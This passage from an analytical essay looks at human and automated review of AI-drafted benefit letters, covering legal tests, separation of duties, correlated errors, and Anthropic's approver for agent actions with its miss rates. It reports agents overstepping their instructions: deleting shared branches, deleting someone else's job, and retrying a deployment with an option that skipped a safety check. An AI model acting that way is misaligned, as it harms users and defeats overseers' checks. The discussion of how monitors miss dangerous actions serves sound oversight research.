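Green's argument is strongest for the systems he had in mind. Most of his evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer has no source that settles the answer. A reviewer who compares the figure 460 with a payment record has a much easier task. Green mentions that the Allegheny County hotline staff overrode many wrong scores, and he says how much better-designed review could achieve is an open empirical question. So his evidence doesn't show that checking letters against files is futile. But his point about legitimacy still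 applies to the letters office. If its managers chose a drafting chain with a 3% error rate because "a person approves every letter", they relied on a check that stops only about a third of the faults.

### Protection, time and appeal

Organisations can change many of the conditions that make reviewers give in. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives a fairly complete list of ways to do so. Its questions include whether the job description states that operators may override the system, and whether they can halt the whole system when they suspect a wider fault, "without risk of reprisal". Each operator should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during review. More than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects, and the people affected should have an accessible way to appeal. After a failure, the organisation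 should look for the root cause rather than someone to blame.

The power to halt the system lets a reviewer stop errors in letters assigned to other reviewers, which the right to refuse single letters doesn't. Suppose she notices that the drafting chain has started using an old payment table. She can refuse the letters in front of her, but her four colleagues will go on approving theirs unless somebody can stop the queue.

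Appeals catch some of the wrong letters that reviewers missed, and they raise $a$, the chance that an escape comes back to the office. If the organisation treats a successful appeal as a fault in the process, this gives it a reason to value accuracy. But the work of appealing falls on people who have already suffered the error. Green notes that many will lack the means or knowledge to use a right to human intervention, and a claimant whom the office has overpaid has no reason to appeal.

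The EDPS agrees with Green on one point. It says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not fit for use until someone fixes it. It describes the checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not for judging legal compliance. The checklist rests on reasonable ideas about what makes review work, but an organisation could tick every box without learning how many errors its reviewers catch.

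### 1,411 professionals who were free to disagree

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, shows what people do when they really can refuse. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

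One group decided alone, a second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were free to reject the AI's advice and often did. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. But they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians,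 while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices to the same extent in every group.

Being free to refuse didn't make participants good at choosing what to refuse. In follow-up interviews, they said they saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

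This is evidence that a right to refuse is not enough on its own. It is a weaker test of that right combined with other safeguards, because the experiment didn't include an appeal, compare different amounts of time or give reviewers a clear standard for refusing. The interviews and workshops involved only 13 volunteers. No document could have shown participants that a particular choice was unfair. At the letters office, the right to refuse should therefore help more with amounts, which reviewers can check against the file, than with judgements such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline. For that judgement, the office would have to write down what counts as a good reason. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, likewise calls for clear guidelines on overriding and continued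 monitoring of outcomes.

### Five legal tests

The law in Europe and California has moved towards asking whether a person's involvement is real, but the tests differ in what they require.

| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must do | What the reviewer must be able to change | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidance | Enough to judge the decision competently | Weigh the output with all the relevant information | The decision | Yes, since 2018 |
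| SCHUFA judgment (EU Court of Justice) | No separate rule | Reach a decision that doesn't draw strongly on the automated score | No separate rule | Yes, since December 2023 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Left to guidance | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Left to guidance, which expects authority to override | Yes, since February 2026 |
| California's automated decision rules | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The decision | Duties begin in January 2027 |
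| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Monitor the system and interpret its output correctly | The output, and whether the system keeps running | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The oldest test comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

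European regulators have rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let an organisation escape the rule by having someone click to approve. Their guidelines, quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's paper *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), state that an organisation can't avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the output, and should consider all the relevant information. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) also includes the requirement for competence and authority. But the Dutch paper acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

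According to Green, EU and UK guidance suggests that a system's decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. But a high approval rate may just mean that the drafts are good, and a manager could lower the rate by having reviewers refuse some letters at random.

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) extended Article 22 to the steps before the final decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. It argued that the lender made the decision and that it only supplied a number. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision, depending on how far the automated result determines what that person does. This comes closer than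 the other tests to checking whether the reviewer would have refused a wrong output.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR because it lets organisations make most serious decisions automatically if they inform people and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Guidance published in 2020 by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already said that a decision doesn't escape the rules just because someone has "rubberstamped" it, and that reviewers should have the competence and authority to override.

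California gives the clearest definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it. The rules don't bind government agencies. A separate state law passed in September 2026 addresses firing by AI alone. It takes effect in January 2027 unless its text sets another date.

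Article 14 of the EU AI Act differs in that it mainly governs how companies design high-risk systems. These systems must let the people overseeing them understand their abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) singles out this bias because the Act names it explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

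These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Is 2.1 minutes enough in law?

None of the five tests sets a minimum time or catch rate, so whether 2.1 minutes per letter is lawful depends on what reviewers do in that time.

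Suppose the letters office is a public agency in an EU country. Its reviewers know the benefit rules and can send letters back, so they probably have the competence and authority that the GDPR guidance expects. But the guidance also expects them to consider all the relevant information, which is harder. If a file runs to 20 pages, a reviewer has about six seconds per page, even if she spends no time on the letter. She would have to rely on the drafting chain's own summary to decide where to look. If she read only the letter and the summary, the office would have a weak case that she had considered all the relevant information.

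The SCHUFA reasoning adds to the risk. If reviewers send out nearly every draft unchanged and rarely open the file, the office draws strongly on the draft, and a court could treat the draft as the real decision. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so applying the judgment to drafts produced and reviewed within one agency would extend it. But it would be odd if an organisation could avoid the judgment by producing the score itself.

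A British office would face the broader question of whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved. A private lender with the same process would not meet California's rules if its reviewers read only the draft, because they wouldn't have analysed the other relevant information. From December 2027, the AI Act would also require the EU office to give its reviewers training, authority and support. It would be hard to argue that reviewers have that support if their quota leaves them no time to open the file.

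However, reviewers can pass these tests without catching many errors. The law can prohibit approval without review much more easily than it can require a good check. If each reviewer opened every file, compared a few facts and felt free to refuse, the office might satisfy the GDPR guidance and, if it were a business in California, the rules there too. Under the search model, it would still catch only 34% of faulty letters and send out 20 a day.

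Failing a test doesn't by itself make the letters unlawful either. In the EU, the office would then need a law that authorises solely automated decisions and protects claimants, who could demand that a person look at their case. In the UK, the consequences would depend on the data used for the decision. The office could still automate a decision based on someone's income, with the required safeguards, but it would have much less room to automate one based on a claimant's back injury, because that is health data.

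## Keeping drafting and approval apart

The letters office could give its reviewers plenty of time, a complete file and real authority to refuse, and still send out letters that nobody meant to approve. This happens if the drafting chain can send letters by itself, or if a later step can change a letter after a reviewer has approved it. Separation of duties, under which nobody authorises what they prepared, is meant to prevent both. Organisations used this rule long before AI, mostly to stop theft.

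### A rule made for thieves

A safe-deposit box traditionally opens only with two keys, the customer's and the bank's. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder included this idea among their design principles as "separation of privilege." *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites the principle alongside later standards for independent checking. If an action needs two keys, different people or programs can hold them, so that no single accident or breach of trust can trigger it.

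In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed applying accounting controls to computer security. A workshop met that October to discuss their proposal. According to its report, published by the US government's standards institute, NIST, as *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, Clark and Wilson argued that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected integrity, which matters more to businesses. They wanted systems to enforce separation of duties, restrict changes to approved procedures and keep an audit trail. When a purchasing department separates duties, for example, one person orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, so a buyer who invents an order needs an accomplice in the warehouse to record a false delivery.

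The rule applies to each transaction, not to a person's whole job. A clerk may both prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, as long as she never issues a cheque for a voucher she prepared.

The collapse of Barings in 1995 showed banks the danger of not separating duties. Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement at its Singapore office, so he could hide his losses in records that someone else should have kept. In 1998 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, issued its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations*, which is still current. Its rule that banks shouldn't give staff conflicting responsibilities also appears in guidance from the Reserve Bank of India. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Control and Mitigation* warns that conflicting duties can conceal errors as well as losses and misconduct.

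The computer security version is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. It requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and then set its systems' permissions to match. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists the control for moderate- and high-impact systems but not for low-impact ones. NIST says the control is meant to limit the abuse of privileges and make it harder to do harm without collusion.

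That aim doesn't fully apply to AI drafts, because the office is mainly worried about mistakes in its drafting chain rather than embezzlement. Separation works well against theft because a second person has to agree to take part. It gives weaker protection against mistakes, which get through whenever the reviewer misses them.

Organisations also have to decide how independent reviewers should be from drafters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence between those who build a system and those who verify it. If the letters office's reviewers report to the manager responsible for the number of letters sent, they lack managerial independence. Even a reviewer who is independent in all three ways may make the same mistakes as the drafter.

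### Four reasons to separate AI drafting from approval

Whoever produced a piece of work tends to judge it kindly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models acting as evaluators recognise their own text and favour it. This doesn't show that a model would approve a wrong payment amount in its own letter, and its own version may sometimes be the better one. But if an office had its drafting model grade its own letters, it couldn't easily tell whether a high grade reflected the letter's quality or the model's preference for its own text. That is a reason to use a different approver, who needn't be a person.

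An impartial approver can still miss a fault that entered early. Each step in the chain builds on the one before, so if the office's system classifies a case wrongly, the retrieval, the summary and the letter will all fit the wrong classification, and the finished letter will be fluent and consistent. Suppose the chain has four steps and each introduces a fault into 0.75% of letters, for a total of roughly the office's 3%. A reviewer who can recognise only the faults from the final writing step will have a catch rate of at most about 25%, however long she reads.

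The selection of evidence can mislead a reviewer even when every step has classified the case correctly. A draft that refuses a claim because of a missed deadline might come with the deadline rule and a copy of the postmarked envelope, but not the hospital letter that explains the delay. The included pages are all genuine and together support the refusal. This can happen without any intent to persuade, because a system that retrieves pages relevant to its own answer tends to omit pages relevant to a different one.

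The last reason to keep drafting and approval apart is to establish who decided to send what, which would matter even if separation caught no errors. If a chain drafts, checks and sends letters while several members of staff are free to step in, it may be impossible to tell afterwards when anyone decided to send a particular letter. An approval step requires someone to make that decision and records who approved which text and when. This is only worth having if the reviewer could have decided otherwise.

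### A letter that goes wrong twice

A claimant who receives 640 a month writes to the office. She begins with her new address, then asks the office to reconsider its refusal to backdate her payments. The classification step labels her letter a change of address. The drafting chain produces a clear, friendly reply that correctly confirms her new address and her unchanged payment of 640 a month. The reviewer compares the reply with the case summary, which also describes a change of address, checks the 640 against the payment record and approves the reply.

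A formatting step then puts the text into the office's standard template. The template's payment field still uses last year's record, so the letter says the claimant will receive 460. She now believes the office has cut her money, nobody has looked at her request, and the deadline for making it again may pass.

The reviewer was conscientious and had an independent source for the amount. She missed one error because it was an omission, and she couldn't have caught the other because it didn't exist yet when she reviewed the reply. Four changes to the process would have given her a chance to catch both.

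**The drafting chain's account can save drafts but has no permission to send anything.** This follows the principle of least privilege, which NIST applies to system processes as well as to people. Only a separate release program has permission to send, and it should be very simple. NIST's controls for moving data between security domains suggest that this program should confirm that the content has completed its checks and then pass it on, without judging the content itself. NIST also prefers a single line of checks, because parallel routes create ways around them. The office should therefore have no "urgent" route that sends letters straight from the drafts folder. The drafting chain should also be unable to create approval records or change who counts as a reviewer.

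**The reviewer sees the original input.** If the claimant's letter appears on the screen, preferably before the chain's label and draft, the reviewer can see that it contains two requests. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 200-word letter takes 50 seconds to read, or 40% of the 2.1 minutes available. The reviewer can't read all of a 20-page file in that time, but she can at least read the part where the claimant makes the request.

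**The facts come from a source the drafter cannot change.** The review screen should fetch the payment record directly from the payments database, which the drafting chain should have no permission to change. If the chain can write notes into the claimant's file, a wrong figure in Monday's summary may look like independent confirmation on Friday. Even if the chain cannot change any records, a wrong claim number from it will make the screen bring up someone else's genuine record. The screen should therefore take the claim number from the claimant's letter.

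The court case *Arbuckle v Tanner* shows how an outside source can expose problems in AI output. Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, describes the case in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. AI-generated transcripts carried a real court transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and then contacted the transcriber. Hopkins points out that nobody discovered the problem by examining the same document more closely.

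**Approval applies to one exact version.** Hopkins also describes *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, in which a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft. If the lawyer's account is right, his review caught the errors and the mistake came later, at filing.

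Software can use a cryptographic hash to prevent a letter from being sent if it was changed after approval. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. When the reviewer approves a letter, the system stores the hash of the finished page with her name, the time, the recipient and any attachments. Just before sending, the release program calculates the hash again. If the two codes differ, the approval lapses and the letter goes back to a reviewer.

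A changed hash doesn't show whether an amount is now wrong or a comma has moved. If an office exempts "minor" changes, somebody has to decide which changes are minor, and the formatting step that turned 640 into 460 would surely have counted as one. It is better to finish all the formatting before review, so that the reviewer sees the page the claimant will see.

An unchanged letter can also become wrong while it waits. If the claimant's payment changes overnight, yesterday's approval is based on outdated information. The approval record should include the version of the payment record that the reviewer saw, and the release program should check that this version is still the latest.

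With these changes in place, the reviewer reads the claimant's letter, notices the request for reconsideration and sends the draft back. The new draft deals with both requests, but the template still prints 460. This time her screen shows the wrong figure next to 640 from the payments database, and she rejects the draft again. The third draft is correct and goes out, but only because she checked the evidence. The design can show her that evidence but can't ensure that she compares it with the draft.

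### An approver that never sees the explanation

Anthropic has built a similar automated approver, which decides whether its programming agent may carry out an action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes how it works. The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This kind of approver was later compared with 1,053 human testers, as discussed above.

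Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the approver into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file was definitely its own, and an approver that read this might believe it. Anthropic removes the results of earlier commands mainly to protect against hostile instructions hidden in those results.

The approver works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which an agent had attempted something dangerous beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

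| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on real overreach | Misses on artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage, which reasons about each flagged action, removes nearly all of the false alarms but also causes most of the misses. In the real cases, the fast filter alone misses 6.6% of the actions it should flag. The reasoning stage adds about 10 percentage points to the miss rate by clearing actions that the filter had correctly flagged.

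The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The approver may do better or worse on those.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had authorised the action. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history, but the approver treated the request as consent. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried changing the approver's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Human reviewers probably face the same difficulty, because they can often tell from an action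 itself that it is dangerous, but whether it is authorised depends on what someone meant.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the approver didn't lower accuracy in Anthropic's tests. When the approver also saw the agent's messages and the results of its commands, it did worse on the cases of real overreach. Anthropic doesn't report by how much, and with only 52 cases a small difference would mean little. An approver that saw only the commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see their requests.

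The restriction has drawbacks. If the agent wants to cancel a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this. It doesn't discuss a second drawback, which is that the approver never sees the agent's doubts, so a remark such as "I'm not certain this branch is ours" wouldn't count against the action. Such admissions are useful evidence, even though the agent's arguments for an action deserve suspicion. A design could pass on only the admissions by giving the agent a separate field for them.

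When one agent delegates part of its task to another, its instructions appear to the second agent as if they came from the user, so everything the second agent does looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the approver at the moment of delegation, when the approver can still compare the instructions with what the user wrote. The approver checks the second agent's work again at the end, but a problem found then produces only a warning.

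At these error rates, if one in every 1,000 checked actions were dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the approver would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones, along with 40 harmless ones. About five in six of its refusals would be mistaken. That is tolerable in programming, where the agent learns why the approver blocked it and usually finds another way. Anthropic considers the approver a clear improvement for people who had switched permission checks off, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing each action carefully.

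### How the drafting model should behave

Permissions and hashes limit what a drafting model can do, but a reviewer's job also depends on how the model behaves within those limits. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's published Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave.

Models increasingly receive approvals second-hand. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, if another AI agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Authority can't grow as it passes down a chain of agents, and Claude should check consequential approvals against other available information. OpenAI's Model Spec has a more general rule with a similar effect. Instructions in files, quoted text or tool outputs carry no authority by default, so the model should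 treat them as information.

At the letters office, a formatting agent might receive the message "the reviewer has passed this letter". Under either document, it should look for the approval record rather than treat the message as permission to send. If it can't find the record, it should stop.

Both companies also want an agent to stay within what someone has authorised. Anthropic's internal incident log includes examples of helpful agents going too far. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it began deleting copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. In a third case, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic describes such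 agents as overeager. They were trying to finish the task, and they treated the user's goal as permission for every step towards it.

It is harder to enforce that a model reports its doubts than that it stays in scope, because no permission setting can make it report uncertainty. Both documents call for it anyway. The change-of-address letter might have turned out differently if the draft had come with a note that the claimant's second paragraph could be a request for reconsideration. Such notes are useful only if they are rare and specific.

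The constitution also says that because Claude works so fast, it may need to take active steps to make sure humans can check its work. A drafting model could do this by giving the page that supports each figure, listing what has changed since the last version and keeping the letter short. It shouldn't add a persuasive account of why the draft is right, because evaluators who read an AI's rationale deferred to the AI more without making better decisions.

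These documents describe the companies' aims but don't show how often the models comply. Anthropic's own log contains cases where its agents didn't comply. An office should therefore build its process so that a model that misbehaves can't send its own draft, and treat good conduct as a help to the reviewer.

### Delay

Separating drafting from approval slows work down, and a two-person rule can be dangerous in an emergency. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces NIST's control, advises organisations to weigh that risk where public safety needs an immediate response. The usual solution is to require two people to start an action but only one to stop it. Any reviewer at the letters office should be able to hold a letter or halt the queue alone, while sending a letter always takes both a draft and an approval.

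Version-bound approval adds its own delay. If later changes voided the approvals of 5% of letters, reviewers would have to recheck 50 letters a day, which would take 105 minutes, or a quarter of one person's working time. Formatting letters before review should remove most of this extra work.

False alarms also hold up work. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, if the refusals are independent. Anthropic keeps the delay small by letting the agent try a safer way, and it calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. A benefits office can copy this only in part, because although it can send a letter back for redrafting automatically, every extra round makes the claimant wait longer for money.

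Some of the delay is work that used to go unrecorded. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but then takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check. The work has moved to someone else, usually someone more expensive. That may still be worth it, but an organisation that counts only the ten minutes saved will blame the delay on separating drafting from approval.

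### Each side relying on the other

A more serious objection is that two checks can make both parties careless. The team that maintains the drafting chain may tolerate more faults because it expects reviewers to catch them, while the reviewers may assume the team has already tested the chain thoroughly.

A little carelessness in drafting can cancel the benefit of review. The office's reviewers catch about 34% of faulty letters, so with 30 faulty drafts a day, about 20 escape. If the team relied on review and let its error rate rise from 3% to 5%, there would be 50 faulty drafts and 33 would escape, compared with 30 if the office had no reviewers and the error rate had stayed at 3%. At this catch rate, the benefit disappears once the error rate rises by about half. If reviewers caught 80% of faulty letters, the error rate would have to rise fivefold.

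It is uncertain whether people relax this much. Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check high-risk medicines, but Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found insufficient evidence that a double check prevents more errors than a single one. One possible reason is that two nurses who look at the same label together barely check it independently. The letters office has an advantage because its reviewer can consult the payments database without asking the drafting team.

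The office can also judge the drafting chain by its error rate before review, and the reviewers by the share of seeded errors they catch. The drafting team then gets no credit for errors that reviewers catch. If the office tracks only the letters that go out wrong, it can miss for months that the chain is getting worse while review is improving, because the two changes offset each other.

### Lost skill

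People who only approve may gradually lose the skill that approval depends on. Mitchell and colleagues take this irony of automation from Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial plants. Bainbridge noted that the operators of an automatic process have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. She added that the first generation of operators relies on skills acquired before automation, which later generations won't have.

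For a long time there was little direct evidence of this with AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

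A loss of that size within months would be alarming, but the study can't establish that the tool caused it. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to use AI or not, so the patients or the workload may have differed in ways that their adjustments didn't account for. Doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the tool was off. The cause matters less for the letters office, because a faulty letter gets through whether the reviewer can no longer spot the error or has stopped looking for it.

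Separation makes this problem worse if the office has one group draft and another only approve. But the rule applies to each transaction, as with the clerk and her vouchers, so a reviewer can decide some claims from scratch and approve drafts of others without approving her own work. Bainbridge similarly proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practise on a simulator.

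Suppose each reviewer spent one working day in 21 deciding claims without AI. The time for each letter would fall from 2.1 minutes to 2.0, and the catch rate from 34.3% to 33.0%, so one more error would get through every two or three days. That is a small loss if the practice preserves the skill reviewers need to catch the other errors. The office could also compare these unaided decisions with what the drafting chain would have written. Reviewers who joined after the chain was introduced would be learning the skill rather than preserving it, and one day a month is probably too little training.

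## When the checker makes the same mistakes as the drafter

When drafting and approval are separate, a second person or program decides on each letter, but that reviewer may overlook the same things as the drafter. If the office's drafting chain tends to miss the second request in a letter that makes two, and its reviewers tend to miss it too, most of those errors will reach claimants however strictly the office separates the roles. A check is most useful when the checker's chance of missing an error is unrelated to the drafter's chance of making it. This property is called independence.

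### Hard letters and easy letters

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee modelled what happens when separately written programs find the same inputs difficult. Ghanem applies their model to AI drafters and checkers in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. For a given letter $x$, let $b(x)$ be the chance that the drafter introduces a fault and $t(x)$ the chance that the checker misses it. Across all letters, the probability that a letter is faulty and escapes is

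$$P_{\text{esc}} = E[b(X)\,t(X)] = E[b(X)]\,E[t(X)] + \text{Cov}(b(X),t(X))$$

The first term is the drafter's error rate times the checker's miss rate. The covariance is positive if the checker is more likely to miss errors in the letters where the drafter is more likely to make them, which happens whenever the same features make a letter hard for both.

Suppose one letter in five is hard, perhaps because the claimant asks for two things at once. The drafting chain errs on 11% of hard letters and 1% of easy ones. Out of 1,000 letters, 22 hard ones and 8 easy ones are then faulty, which gives the office's usual 3%. A checker who misses 30% of faults in both kinds lets 9 faulty letters through. A checker who misses 70% of faults in hard letters and 20% in easy ones also averages 30% across all letters, but lets 17 through because most faults are in the hard letters.

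Ghanem defines the coincident-failure ratio as the actual escape rate divided by the rate that independence would predict:

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{esc}}}{P_{\text{emit}} \times P_{\text{miss}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{emit}}$ is the drafter's error rate and $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the checker's miss rate on faults planted without regard to where the drafter goes wrong. For the second checker, the ratio is 17/9, about 1.9. If the office tested this checker with faults spread evenly over its letters, it would expect the checker to catch 70% of them, but the checker would catch only 43% of the drafting chain's own faults.

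| Checker | Misses in hard letters | Misses in easy letters | Average miss rate | Escapes per 1,000 letters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9 | 1.0 |
| Weak on hard letters | 70% | 20% | 30% | 17 | 1.9 |
| Strong on hard letters | 10% | 35% | 30% | 5 | 0.6 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30 | 1.0 |

The third checker does better than an independent checker would because it is strong where the drafter is weak. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately using different methods can in principle achieve this. The last row shows why the ratio is informative only alongside the miss rate, since a reviewer who approves everything unread is perfectly independent of the drafter but catches nothing.

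Two models may make the same errors because they learned from the same data, descend from the same earlier model, went through the same vendor's training or work from the same sources. Ghanem calls all of this a "shared generative substrate" and points out that switching vendor changes only part of it. If two vendors' models both read the case summary from the office's drafting chain, neither will take into account a hospital letter that the summary left out.

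### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programmers at two universities, who separately wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

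In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

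Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. These programs often used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several companies' models.

Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but a single bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and any two sound programs outvote it. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of these couldn't fail because at least two of their three programs were flawless. Among the 7,000 trios in which at least two programs had faults, voting removed every failure in only 22%.

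A broader test gave a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 contest-style programming problems in five languages. Taking the majority result of five solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

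Groups from a single model were nevertheless more reliable overall, at 94%, probably because more of them came from stronger models. An accurate checker that makes some of the same mistakes as the drafter can therefore be better than a weak one that doesn't.

Nogueira and colleagues calculated the independence figure as if all tests of the same general type were equally hard. Some of the overlap may therefore come from tests that almost any programmer would fail, rather than from anything particular to AI models. The cause of the overlap doesn't change how many errors get past an office's review.

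### Better models, more similar errors

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would agree more than 33% of the time.

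This agreement was only about 2 percentage points higher between models from the same company, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, it was about 7 points higher. Buying the checker from a different vendor may therefore help less than the office hopes. On both leaderboards, more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors as each other.

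Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared models of similar ability from different developers. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that each pair's accuracy would produce by chance.

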